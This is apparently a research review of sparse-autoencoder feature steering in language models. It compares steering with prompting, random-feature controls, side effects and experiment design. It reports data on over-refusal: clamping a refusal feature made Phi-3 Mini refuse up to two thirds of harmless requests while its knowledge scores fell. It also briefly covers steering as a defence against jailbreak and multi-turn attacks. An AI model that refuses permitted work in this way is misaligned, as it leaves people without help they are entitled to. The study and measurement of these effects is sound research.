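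An LLM judge identified each question's type and scored its format from 0 to 5 on whether it was a single, clear, natural question. For Gemma 2 9B, Morise reports each method's best result among settings with an average format score of at least 4.9. Like matching output KL, this threshold prevents a method from getting a better result just by steering more strongly, but it limits visible damage rather than the total change in the model's predictions. The table shows the percentage of questions of the intended type on 200 topics and includes SDCV, Zhao and colleagues' filtered contrastive vector, for comparison.

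| Question type | Prompt | Morise, layer 20 | Morise, layer 31 | SDCV, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | 97.5 | 79.0 | 80.0 | 78.0 |
| Causes | 94.0 | 95.0 | 100 | 94.0 |
| Scope | 25.5 | 64.0 | 92.5 | 59.5 |
| Consequences | 100 | 95.5 | 96.0 | 94.5 |
| Implementation | 75.0 | 99.5 | 100 | 97.5 |
| Evidence | 91.0 | 76.0 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| Alternatives | 91.0 | 96.5 | 94.0 | 95.5 |

At layer 31, Morise's vectors beat the prompt on five of the seven types. SDCV beat it on four and tied on one, so much of the success does not depend on the new way of selecting features.

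The comparison put the prompt at a disadvantage. Morise tried 17 coefficients and two cost limits for each type on 200 topics and reported the best result on those same topics, but used only one prompt, whose wording the paper does not give. The 3-point lead on alternatives is small enough to be due to chance or to picking the best result.

About three quarters of the vectors' average lead comes from questions about scope, where the prompt performed very badly. The judge's criteria for scope may be part of the reason. To build the vectors, Morise had another model write 16,000 questions of each type and kept those that the judge assigned to the intended type. The judge accepted only 64% of the scope questions, compared with 89% to 98% for the other types. The scope vector was therefore built from more than 10,000 questions that this judge had classified as scope. A prompt that included a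 few of those questions would have been a fairer comparison.

Neither score measures whether the question is still about the given topic. The judge is told to ignore relevance when identifying the question type, and the format score does not cover it. A steered model could therefore score well on both by asking a well-formed implementation question about the wrong policy, which AxBench would penalise.

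The results were more mixed on Llama 3.1 8B. When the steered outputs had a format score of at least 4.5, Morise's vectors did much better than the prompt on evidence (85% against 54.5%) and much worse on causes (44% against 85.5%).

### From topics to sentiment, stance and truthfulness

AxBench mainly rewards a model for introducing a subject. In one of Jørgensen and Hansen's examples, someone asks how to say "good evening" in French. With the alcohol feature strengthened, the model answers "Bonsoir" and adds advice to drink responsibly, which earns 1.5 out of 2. Steering sentiment, stance or truthfulness instead requires changing how the model treats a subject already under discussion. AxBench's concepts can also mostly be detected from vocabulary, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914 at detecting them, compared with 0.942 for the best method.

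Of the three, sentiment is the most similar to the concepts in AxBench, because favourable and unfavourable texts use different words. Prompting should therefore be a strong competitor to SAE steering. However, the low SAE scores in AxBench do not apply directly to sentiment, where Liu and colleagues found the opposite order, with groups of SAE features doing better than CAA on both of their models.

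Liu and colleagues also tried adding neighbours of the top-ranked features on Gemma 3 12B, giving less weight to those whose decoder directions were less similar. The success rate for sentiment rose by 1.3 to 2.8 points with three of the four rankings and fell by 0.2 points with the fourth. In a test on making text less toxic, simply using ten times as many features lowered success, so the choice of neighbours seems to matter. They did not include a prompt baseline, so their sentiment results don't show whether steering works better than prompting.

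For stance, Anthropic's experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet allows a rough comparison. Prompts shifted the model's answers on abortion by up to 70 points and the strongest single features by about 50, so prompting seems to have been at least as effective. Morise's task resembles stance in one respect, because the topic is supposed to stay fixed while the purpose of the sentence changes. Success on that task suggests that SAE features can control more than subject matter, but not that they can reverse a position.

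Of the three targets, truthfulness is the furthest from what these benchmarks test. A chat model is already meant to tell the truth, so a prompt that warns about common misconceptions or tells the model to admit when it does not know would be a more useful baseline than "tell the truth". The output score is also a poor guide to truth features. The true answer is "Canberra" to one question and "1992" to another, so a feature that made answers more truthful would not consistently promote the same words, and Arad and colleagues' filter would probably discard it.

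### Uses for steering when a prompt works as well

Steering could still be useful where the person writing the prompt is not the one who should control the behaviour. A company that runs a model can add a vector that users cannot read or edit. Wu and colleagues list vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions, among the weaknesses of existing methods. Morise tested steering on 100 jailbreak prompts and found that it raised the average harmlessness rating from 4.47 to 4.86 out of 5. The experiment did not compare steering with a protective system prompt, or include harmless requests to check whether the model had begun to refuse too much. A contrary prompt can also counteract a vector. Frising and Balcells found that describing an extraverted character in the prompt cancelled their steering.

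A developer can also switch steering on and off while the model is writing, whereas a prompt stays in the context throughout. Morise added a vector at a single token and found little direct effect on the model's activity at the next one, so the effect of steering largely ends when the developer stops applying it, although the text already written remains. A developer can also make steering depend on the model's internal activity, such as Ferrando and colleagues' "unknown" feature, which isn't possible with a prompt.

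Some behaviours are easier to illustrate than to describe, as the scope questions suggest. Steering methods can use these examples, but so can few-shot prompts and fine-tuning. In AxBench, LoReFT made far better use of the examples than difference in means did.

Feature steering is most clearly useful in research. Jørgensen and Hansen describe it as controlled damage to a model and consider it less useful in a finished product, but it can test whether a feature's label is right. If a feature appears to represent praise, strengthening it should make the text more favourable. If it doesn't, that is evidence that the label is wrong or that the feature has little influence on the output. A prompt can also make the text more favourable, but it doesn't test the feature.

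## Whether the chosen feature causes the change, and what else it changes

If strengthening a feature for praise makes a model's reviews more favourable, the feature may control praise, or any change of that size to the model's activations might have altered the reviews. A random-feature control tests the second possibility by repeating the experiment with a randomly chosen feature or direction at the same strength.

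Suppose 20% of a model's reviews are favourable without steering and 50% are favourable with the praise feature strengthened. If shifting the model's activations by the same amount in random directions also raises the figure to about 50%, the result is no evidence that the praise feature matters. If the random shifts raise it only to 22%, nearly all of the gain comes from that feature.

The control matters most when success means making something worse, as in SAE-SSV's test of false answers, because general damage to the model can produce the same result.

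### Random pushes of equal size

Privacy research has the same problem, because it aims to make a model worse at recalling something. In *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026; not the team behind the TRAIT questionnaire) tried to stop models from repeating personal details they had memorised. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 9B on invented medical notes, each ending with a patient's name, ID number, phone number and email address. They then trained SAEs at three layers of each model, which gave 36 combinations of model, layer and type of detail. For each combination, they chose the feature that most reduced the log-probability of the true detail when suppressed.

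To suppress feature i, they subtracted twice its contribution at every token:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - 2 f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Subtracting the feature's contribution once would cancel it, so subtracting it twice pushes the activation equally far past zero. The control pushed the activation just as far at each token, but in one random direction used for all tokens. It is called "coherence-matched" because the feature's direction also stays the same across tokens; the term doesn't refer to how coherent the text is.

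Of the 36 features, 17 worked by the usual standard, a fall in log-probability. Lee and colleagues also required the true detail to drop in the model's ranking of possible tokens, and both effects to be at least five times those of the random push. Only one feature passed, and lowering the required ratio from five to two raised the number to three.

The feature that passed, which was for names at layer 16 of Llama, had nearly 2,000 times the effect of a random direction. Suppressing it changed scores on three knowledge tests by at most one point. But at layer 20 of Gemma, random directions reduced the log-probability more than the chosen feature did for all four types of detail.

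Other features from the same SAE are a harder control to beat than random directions. At layer 8 of Llama, the feature chosen for names easily beat random directions, but 14 of 20 other features from the same SAE beat it when pushed equally hard. Later layers may respond weakly to a random direction, which would make it easy to beat.

Lee and colleagues chose each feature using only ten records, so some of the failures may be due to poor choices rather than a lack of suitable features. They also set a feature to zero and measured how much of the model's preference for the memorised detail remained. For 146 of 150 features, the remaining preference was between half and twice what remained after a random change of equal size. This test is less convincing than it sounds, because if removing a feature destroyed 40% of the preference and the random change destroyed none, the ratio would be 0.6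 and the feature would still count as no different from random.

Good features can pass a random control clearly. Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAESCIENTIST-BENCH*, built one into the score of a benchmark in which AI agents search an SAE for Gemma 2 9B for the feature that best matches a concept, such as Portuguese or tax filings. An LLM judge rates from 0 to 4 how strongly a text shows the concept, and the score is

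$$\text{Steering} = 100 \times \max\left(0,\ \frac{T_{\text{feature}} - \max(T_{\text{unsteered}},\, T_{\text{random}})}{4}\right)$$

where each T is an average rating. Ratings of 3.0 with the feature, 0.2 without steering and 0.4 with a random direction would give a score of 65. Reference features curated by experts scored 57.8, about 2.3 points on the judge's scale above the stronger of the two controls.

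The best agent scored 31.5 on steering. The agents' features were almost as good as the experts' at distinguishing texts about the concept from other texts, with a best score of 92.9 out of 100, compared with 98.9 for the experts' features. Tan and colleagues adjusted the steering strength for the agents' features but not for the experts', which may explain part of the gap in steering scores. The concepts were mostly languages, document types and specialist subjects. Neither this study nor the one on personal data tested sentiment, stance or truthfulness.

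### SAEs with random parts

A random push tests one feature, but Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether the whole SAE needs to have learned anything. They first made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained SAEs of four designs to recover those directions. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the fourth recovered 43%.

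In a real model nobody knows the true directions, so Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with some parts fixed at random values. In one version, the decoder directions stayed at their random initial values. In another, they could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with those initial values.

The version with limited movement scored 0.88 on a test of how well short descriptions predict a feature's activity, nearly matching the 0.90 of a normal SAE. RAVEL tests whether an edit can change one fact about a subject without changing others. For example, a successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say its people speak French. On this test, the version with limited movement scored up to 0.78, against 0.72 to 0.74 for normal SAEs.

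The directions in this version are only partly random, because a direction of length 1 that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a learned component of length 0.6. That leaves plenty of room for learning, since two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, which has 2,304 dimensions, typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02. With fully fixed directions, the RAVEL score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, so training does help, but less than one might expect.

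Korznikov and colleagues used contrastive identification to choose one feature per concept, the one whose average activation differed most between texts with and without the concept, and then used it to classify new texts. The concepts included sentiment, professions, languages and news topics. At one sparsity setting, normal SAEs and SAEs with fixed random decoder directions both averaged 0.70 over all the concepts, where guessing gives 0.50. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will separate favourable from unfavourable reviews even if their decoder directions are random. A large difference in average activation is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has learned a direction for sentiment.

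Korznikov and colleagues did not steer generated text, so they did not test whether the best sentiment feature from a random dictionary would also change a review. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as proof that SAEs are useless. RAVEL comes closer to truthfulness because it changes factual statements, but it measures control over which fact the model states, not whether the model tells the truth.

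### How strength changes what a feature does

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, repeated Anthropic's style of feature steering on Llama 3.1 8B, using the Llama Scope SAEs for all 32 layers. They reproduced Anthropic's results qualitatively, but the effects were fragile and depended on the layer, steering strength and context, according to the summary by Lee and colleagues. The replication did not test sentiment, stance or truthfulness, but it used a model of the same size and family as the personality study.

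Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) show in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* that a feature's label can be misleading at some steering strengths. Researchers usually label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most, then check the label by steering at one typical strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered with single features and groups of features at a range of strengths, and compared the results with steering along random directions.

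One feature in the small chat model Qwen3-1.7B is most active when the model says it has no thoughts or emotions of its own, so the feature was labelled "AI self-disclaimer". In a test of steering with this feature, the model answered each of eight questions about itself, such as "Are you sentient?", 12 times at every strength.

| Coefficient | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
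| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Answers flagged as broken | 10.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.1% |

Weakening the feature at −1000 removed the disclaimers, but strengthening it did too. At +500, the model often described itself in the voice of a philosopher, "deep in contemplation and introspection". A researcher who tried only −1000 would have concluded that the label was right.

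The answers at +500 were also much worse than the table suggests. The rules for flagging broken text detect only very short answers and words or characters repeated many times in a row, so they missed repeated phrases. Only 12 of the 96 answers were varied and free of repeated five-word sequences, compared with 89 without steering.

A cleaner example is a feature in Gemma 2 2B whose label combines self-disclaimers with comparisons to humans. Weakening it reduced disclaimers from 97% to 61% of answers, but also increased the share of answers in which the model wrote as "we" from 6% to 100%. The text stayed as varied as it was without steering. Weakening a feature for praise could similarly change the tone of a review without making it more critical.

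Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's results show that labels can mislead in this way, but not how common such switches are. They screened 50 features in Qwen and found no other coherent case, partly because much of the text was already breaking down at the strengths where its style changed. The rule they had fixed in advance missed even the self-disclaimer feature.

Steering with several features at once caused damage that none of them caused alone at the same coefficient. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen combined the self-disclaimer feature with one for the philosophy of mind and one for wonder and the cosmos. The model still wrote an intact recipe for tomato soup when any one of the three was weakened, but weakening all three together made it replace some of the content of its recipes with meaningless codes, as in "Primary Ingredient: Tomato Vc. 100+".

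Across six prompts, such codes appeared in 7 of 72 answers when all three features were weakened, and in 6 of 2,400 when random directions disturbed the residual stream by the same amount. Weakening five other sets of three features produced no codes in 360 answers, though it did more damage of other kinds. The codes are therefore largely specific to these three features. Some loss of quality seems to come with any disturbance of this size, since random directions alone cut the variety of the vocabulary by about a third.

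The study is about how models talk about themselves, but its finding on groups of features matters for steering sentiment because SAE-SSV, Liu and colleagues, and Kaneko and colleagues all steer with many features. Testing each feature separately would not show what the features do together.

### The cost of steering refusal and sentiment

Even when the chosen feature causes the intended change, it may also cause others. Anthropic's gender bias feature also changed the age bias score. An early and clear example is the feature that O'Brien and colleagues used to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse more harmful requests. They took candidates from the features active during a single refusal, clamped each one to a high value, and kept the one that raised refusals most consistently. Several other candidates had no such effect, so the change in refusals depends on which feature is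 clamped.

The table compares a system prompt that tells the model to consider safety with clamping the feature to 10 and to 12. All figures are percentages, and the requests come from the WildGuard test set.

| | Unsteered | Safety prompt | Feature at 10 | Feature at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 58.3 | 69.5 | 90.7 | 96.0 |
| Harmless requests refused | 6.0 | 18.1 | 40.6 | 68.4 |
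| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68.8 | 68.0 | 58.6 | 36.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 65.0 | 67.2 | 60.1 | 53.8 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 82.5 | 83.5 | 70.0 | 35.6 |

At a steering strength of 12, the model refused nearly all harmful requests but also two thirds of harmless ones. Its accuracy on arithmetic fell by more than half, and its MMLU score fell close to the 25% expected from guessing. The model did not refuse any of the benchmark questions, so refusals do not explain the lower scores. Steering seems to have damaged abilities with no obvious connection to refusal, but the table cannot show whether the damage comes from the feature itself or from the strength of the steering.

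In a separate test of attacks spread over several messages, clamping the feature to 12 reduced the success rate from 55.9% to 32.6%. The safety prompt reduced it to 29.4% and had almost no effect on accuracy, so steering had no clear advantage there.

The steering was meant to change refusals, but it also lowered the TruthfulQA score by 11 points. Scores on the other benchmarks fell by much more, so general damage to the model is a more likely cause than a specific shift towards falsehood.

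Steering sentiment has its own drawback. *From Black Box to Controller* (2026) reports the perplexity of a model's text and how often its continuations were positive as the steering coefficient rose. Without steering, the model continued half of the neutral prompts positively and almost none of the negative ones.

| Coefficient | Positive, neutral prompts | Positive, negative prompts | Perplexity |
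|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 72.1% | 35.5% | 27.3 |
| 0.6 | 98.0% | 98.4% | 33.8 |
| 1.5 | 98.9% | 99.0% | 85.8 |
| 2.1 | 99.2% | 99.2% | 125.8 |

Raising the coefficient to 0.6 gives nearly all of the gain in positivity and increases perplexity modestly. Going from 0.6 to 2.1 adds about one point of positivity and almost quadruples perplexity. Choosing the coefficient by success rate alone would therefore select the worst text in the table. Perplexity also doesn't measure whether the facts in a review stay the same.

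### Predicting side effects before steering

Checking every feature for side effects takes many runs of the model, so it would help to predict side effects from the SAE alone or from ordinary activations. Duan (2026) tried this in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, measuring two properties of 300 features in each of four models.

Stability is how consistently the feature changes the model's next-token scores in different contexts. Duan takes the cosine similarity between the change in each context and the average change, so a stability of 1 means that the feature changes the scores in the same proportions in every context. Collateral change is the number of features at a later layer whose activations change by more than a small threshold.

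The predictors include how close a feature's decoder direction is to those of other features, how often the feature is active together with others, and how widely its direction affects next-token scores. Duan used these predictors to rank held-out features, then used new texts to compare the features rated clean with those rated messy.

| Model | Stability: correlation | Stability: clean / messy | Collateral: correlation | Collateral: clean / messy |
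|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.55 | 0.61 / 0.54 | 0.56 | 3.49 / 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.59 | 0.88 / 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.68 / 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.40 | 0.17 / 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.43 / 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.22 / 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.21 / 0.28 |

(The correlations are between predicted and measured ranks. For the comparison of clean and messy features, Duan ignored the sign of the cosine and divided collateral change by the size of the feature's effect.)

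The predictions are useful, but their benefits vary by model. On Llama, the features rated clean caused about a quarter less collateral change but were no more stable. On Pythia, they were more stable, with no reliable difference in collateral change. Only on GPT-2 did they do better on both measures. The best single predictor also differed between models, so a rule that works on one may fail on another.

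For Gemma and Llama, the average similarity of only about 0.2 means that a feature's effect on the next token in one context is a poor predictor of its effect in another. This fits the dependence on context that Ronge and colleagues found.

Duan did not test named attributes such as sentiment, or have the models write text. Duan added each decoder direction once, with a coefficient of 1, at the end of a short Wikipedia passage. Steering in practice usually uses a much larger coefficient and adds the direction at every token. Changes to other features are not always harmful. For example, strengthening praise should also change later features for compliments and enthusiasm.

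Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, predict how strongly one has to steer with a feature to change the model's behaviour. They steered with features related to refusal and recorded the smallest coefficient that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. Their main predictor is crowding, the average cosine similarity between a feature's decoder direction and its 50 nearest neighbours.

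Features in crowded regions tended to need smaller coefficients. The rank correlation was −0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, −0.29 at the same layer of the 2B model, and about −0.2 on Llama 3.1 8B. Given a random pair with one feature that needed a coefficient of at most 3 and one that didn't, crowding and two related measures ranked the two correctly 61% to 82% of the time, depending on the model and layer. But these measures explained almost none of the variation in the coefficient. A researcher could therefore use crowding to decide which features to try first, but not how strongly to steer with them.

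On Qwen3-8B, crowding did not predict which responsive features would need stronger steering. At layer 36 of Gemma 2 9B, 46% of the features did not reach the threshold at any coefficient tried. In a sample checked by an independent judge, the keyword search used to count refusals found only 57.5% of them.

Khan and colleagues attribute the pattern to overlap between feature directions. Pushing along one direction also pushes along its neighbours, and the neighbours of easily steered features were more closely aligned with refusal. If this is right, a feature may be easy to steer because its neighbours add to the effect. In GPT-2, Duan found that crowded features caused more collateral change, with a rank correlation of 0.47. The features that are easiest to steer could therefore have the most side effects. Khan and colleagues raise this possibility but leave it to future work, and neither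 study tested it on sentiment, stance or truthfulness.

### Whether a feature reappears after retraining

Training an SAE starts from random weights, so another run on the same data may produce different features. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) trained SAEs on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, from three random starting points. They counted a feature as shared between two SAEs only if both its encoder weights and its decoder direction closely matched those of a feature in the other SAE. Fewer than 2% of the features in use were shared.

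They then added a penalty on large weights to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} = \mathcal{L} + \lambda_w\left(\|W_{\text{enc}}\|^2 + \|W_{\text{dec}}\|^2\right)$$

W_enc contains the encoder weights, and W_dec contains the decoder directions. Since every decoder direction had a fixed length of 1, the penalty could shrink only the encoder weights. The share of features that reappeared rose to about 35%.

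The improvement is smaller in absolute terms. In the SAEs that Jedryszek and Crook used for steering, the penalty cut the number of features in use from 16,384 to 1,699. At the reported rates, the number of shared features rose from at most about 330 to roughly 600. They suspect that much of the benefit comes from the SAE being smaller.

Steering with a particular feature can still work when few features reappear in other SAEs, because the feature's decoder direction has the same effect on the model whether or not another SAE contains it. But a low rate of reappearance weakens the claim that the feature is a natural unit of the model. A researcher who retrains the SAE may also have to search for a sentiment feature again and may not find an equivalent one. Jedryszek and Crook studied features in general and did not look at sentiment, stance or truthfulness. SAEs for larger models may behave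 differently.

Jedryszek and Crook also tested whether the penalty made features better for steering. An LLM judge assessed whether steered text was closer than unsteered text to the feature's description. The success rate rose from 6.3% without the penalty to 13.0% with it. However, they excluded 115 of the 300 features sampled from the SAE with the penalty because those features had no valid description. Counting them as failures would reduce the 13.0% to 8.0%, which is close enough to 6.3% that the difference could be due to chance.

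The penalty also raised the correlation between the quality of a feature's description and steering success, but only from 0.06 to 0.14, so description quality remained a poor predictor.

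## What an experiment must show for control to count as reliable

The claim about other attributes is based on a personality experiment. The table compares that experiment with the two broadest tests of those attributes. "New data" means texts or questions from a different source than the ones used to find the features.

| | Zhang and colleagues: personality | He and colleagues: sentiment, politics, falsehood | Kaneko and colleagues: sentiment, truthfulness |
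|---|---|---|---|
| Steered both ways | Yes | No | Sentiment only, with both directions in one figure |
| Tested on new data | Yes, a questionnaire | Yes, except for politics | No, held-out parts of the same datasets |
| Matched strength | No | No | Yes, by output KL |
| Compared with a prompt | Only in the appendix's table of scores | No | No |
| Random-feature control | No | No success rates given | No results given |
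| Measured off-target effects | Partly, on social skills | No | No |
| Checked the judge against people | Yes, for choosing features | No ratings given | No |

None of the three experiments passes every test, and the two on sentiment and truthfulness lack a comparison with prompting, a random-feature control and a judge whose ratings were checked against people's. Other experiments include some of these checks. Anthropic compared steering with prompting on the topic of abortion and looked for off-target effects, and Ferrando and colleagues steered with random features at the same strength. But a reader can't combine these results, because the models, features and strengths differ. A vector that still works on a new dataset in one study might do no better than a prompt if someone compared them.

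### Six requirements

*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of adapting language models and distinguishes three properties. Reliability means stable behaviour over repeated trials and similar inputs, generalisation means success in settings not seen in training, and specificity means leaving other behaviour unchanged. A steering method can have one of these properties and lack another. The paper rates the evidence on the reliability of dictionary-based steering, which includes steering with SAEs, as mixed or thin.

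For sentiment, stance and truthfulness, it helps to split these properties further:

- The attribute strengthens steadily as the coefficient rises above zero and weakens steadily as it falls below.
- Few individual prompts move the wrong way.
- The effect carries over to new wording and new topics.
- Everything else about the text, such as its facts, stays the same.
- The text stays as coherent as it was without steering.
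- The result repeats with new random seeds and with another SAE for the same model.

### Prompts that move the wrong way

The best evidence on individual prompts comes from steering without SAEs. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested CAA on 40 multiple-choice datasets with two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. Each question has one option that shows the target behaviour and one that does not. They measured how much higher the model scored the first option than the second at seven steering coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5, then fitted a straight line to the results for each question. The slope is positive if the vector works as intended on that question and negative if it has the opposite effect.

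Most earlier work had looked only at averages over a whole dataset. When Tan and colleagues calculated the slope for each question, it was negative for almost half the questions in several datasets. An average can hide this. If 60 questions out of 100 have a slope of +2 and the other 40 have a slope of −1, the average is +0.8, and the vector seems to work.

Part of the variation between questions came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues had randomised whether the target behaviour was option A or B, so the vector should not have favoured either letter. Yet the models were often easier to steer towards the behaviour when it was under one particular letter, and that letter varied by dataset. On some datasets, most of the variation between questions remained unexplained. Datasets that steered well in one model also tended to steer well in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77, so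 a poor set of sentiment pairs would probably work badly in more than one model.

Ostermann and colleagues rate the reliability of difference vectors such as CAA as commonly demonstrated, which seems too favourable given these results. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a thesis that looks for the causes in the models' activations, notes that in the same data, vectors generalise best when the model already shows the target behaviour without steering. This is a further problem for steering stance, where the aim is usually to move a model away from its default position.

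None of this shows how often SAE features push prompts the wrong way. The closest evidence comes from Cho and colleagues, who found that about a fifth of the changes in MMLU answers were from right to wrong.

With written answers, some prompts will appear to move the wrong way by chance. Suppose a prompt produces a favourable review half the time and steering has no effect on it. If the researcher compares one steered review with one unsteered review, the steered one will look worse in a quarter of cases. Even with 20 reviews per condition, the difference between the two success rates has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. The researcher should therefore also compare two batches of unsteered reviews, count how many prompts appear to move the wrong way, and treat only the excess over that count as a real effect of steering.

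A slope can also hide the fact that an effect doesn't change steadily with the coefficient. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's "AI self-disclaimer" feature removed disclaimers at both ends of the range, but a straight line through their five results has a slope of only −4.5 points per 500 units of coefficient, which wrongly suggests that the feature did very little. Reporting the result at every coefficient would show the rise and fall.

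### New wording and another SAE

Tan and colleagues also tested their vectors alongside instructions telling the model to show more or less of the behaviour. Steering mostly still worked well on the same datasets as before, with rank correlations of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, but its effects were weaker on average. A test with a contrary instruction is worth including in stance experiments, since users will often ask for the opposite of what the developer wants.

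A feature can keep responding to reworded text after it has lost much of its influence on the output. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, found this in GPT-2 Small on a task where the model has to finish a sentence with the right one of two names. When he reworded the prompts, features for particular names stayed active in much the same pattern, but their effect on the model's choice shrank considerably. Features that distinguished the names better tended to have weaker effects, with a correlation of −0.56.

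This evidence comes from one small model and one narrow task, but it reveals a gap in the personality study. Zhang and colleagues checked their features on reworded sentences but did not repeat the steering with reworded questions. A sentiment experiment should include both checks.

Repeating an experiment with another SAE is harder, because the second SAE may contain no matching feature. The fair test is to repeat the whole procedure, from the search to the steering, and compare the success rates, whether or not the two features look alike. This is already possible for the model in the personality study, since Courtis and Hu used a separately trained public SAE for its layer 19. The two SAEs should come from the same layer, because Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) found in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* that SAE reconstructions preserved Llama 3 8B's predictions much better in later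 layers than in early and middle ones.

An experiment should also repeat training from several random seeds. Thousands of outputs from a single trained SAE can show that it works, but not that an SAE trained from a different seed would. Kaneko and colleagues trained every method from five seeds and treated each seed, not each output, as one observation in their significance tests.

### An experiment for each attribute

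In all three designs below, the researcher divides the data into one part for finding features, one for choosing a feature and its coefficients, and one for a single final test. They record the criteria for success and failure before that test, as Munigety recommends.

The test compares the chosen feature with no steering, a carefully written prompt, a CAA vector and 20 random features from the same SAE. The researcher applies each vector at two positive and two negative coefficients, chosen so that every vector produces the same output KL. If the chosen feature were no better than the random ones, it would have a 1 in 21 chance of beating all 20. The prompt has no coefficient to adjust, so the researcher compares it on success and side effects.

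**Sentiment.** The researcher uses paired film reviews to find and choose features, then tests them on reviews of restaurants, hotels and train journeys. Every test prompt contains six facts, such as the price of the soup and a 40-minute wait, and asks for a review that mentions them all. The researcher measures the tone of each review, how many of the six facts it states correctly, and the share of reviews that are incoherent or repetitive.

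Steering with a good sentiment feature would change "we waited an infuriating 40 minutes" to "the 40 minutes flew by". Control has failed if the reviews become favourable by leaving out the wait, if only film reviews change, or if a negative coefficient makes reviews bland instead of critical. A prompt asking for a warm review that keeps every fact is a demanding baseline. If the prompt does as well, the feature may still control sentiment, but there is little practical reason to use it.

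The search for stance features needs four kinds of text about a policy such as a car ban: cheerful supporters, angry supporters, cheerful opponents and angry opponents. The researcher keeps only features that separate supporters from opponents in both moods, which removes features that track mood alone.

The test asks about the ban in two forms, "Should the council ban cars from the centre?" and "Should the council keep the centre open to cars?" If Δ is the change in the share of "yes" answers, the change in support for the ban is

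$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta_{\text{ban}} - \Delta_{\text{open}}\right)$$

If steering raises "yes" from 50% to 70% on both questions, the formula gives a change in support of zero. If "yes" rises to 70% on the first question and falls to 30% on the second, the formula gives a 20-point rise in support.

Each question also comes from users who favour the ban, oppose it or give no view. Raters label each written answer as supportive, opposed, neutral or off-topic, and check any figures or quotations. Control has failed if the answers follow the user's view, if the model merely stops taking a position, or if it invents evidence for its new position. Questions on unrelated policies show how specific the effect is. A feature that also changes answers about abortion probably controls which political side the model takes, and the researcher should describe it that way.

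The search for truthfulness features uses true and false answers that match in length, tone and grammar, such as "Canberra is the capital" and "Sydney is the capital". For the test, the researcher runs the unsteered model 20 times on each question in a large pool and keeps the questions it gets right between 20% and 80% of the time. Steering can help on these because the model already produces the true answer sometimes. Some questions will have entered this group by luck, so the comparison needs a fresh set of unsteered answers. The test also includes questions about invented people, where the correct response is to decline to answer.

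Raters mark each answer as true, false or declined, and put incoherent answers in a separate category. The table shows three made-up results for 100 answerable questions.

| | True | False | Declined | True, as share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 45 | 45 | 10 | 50% |
| Steering A | 45 | 15 | 40 | 75% |
| Steering B | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50% |
| Steering C | 55 | 35 | 10 | 61% |

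Steering A makes the model more cautious but produces no additional true statements. It looks best if the researcher counts only the answers given. Steering B produces five more true statements only because the model attempts every question, and it is wrong as often as before. Only steering C should count as a gain in truthfulness, because the model makes more true statements, a larger share of its answers are true, and it declines no more often.

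Control has also failed if random features produce the same gain, or if the model starts inventing birthdays for people who don't exist.

### How many outputs to collect

Suppose steering really raises the success rate from 45% to 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the researcher needs this many independent outputs in each condition:

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

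Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% chance. The result is 7.84 × 0.495 / 0.01, or about 390 outputs per condition. Detecting a rise of 5 points instead of 10 would take about four times as many. With 50 outputs per condition, the rise would have to be about 28 points for the same chance of detecting it.

A gain is harder to detect when steering moves the output the wrong way on some prompts. In a multiple-choice test, the researcher can compare the answers to each question with and without steering, and only the answers that change provide information about the gain. If steering corrects 10 answers in 100 and spoils none, about 76 questions are enough to detect the gain. If it corrects 30 and spoils 20, the net gain is still 10 points, but detecting it takes about 390 questions.

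The 390 outputs should come from as many different prompts as possible. Ten outputs from each of 39 prompts would measure steering well on those prompts, but would give much less information about how it works on others.

### Screening hundreds of features

Zhang and colleagues' comparison of the LLM judge with psychologists included 723 candidate features. If none of 723 features had any effect, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would still make about 36 appear to work (723 × 0.05). The personality study relied on people reading the answers instead of a significance test, so this figure doesn't estimate its errors. But anyone who replaces those readers with an automatic test will face the problem of false positives.

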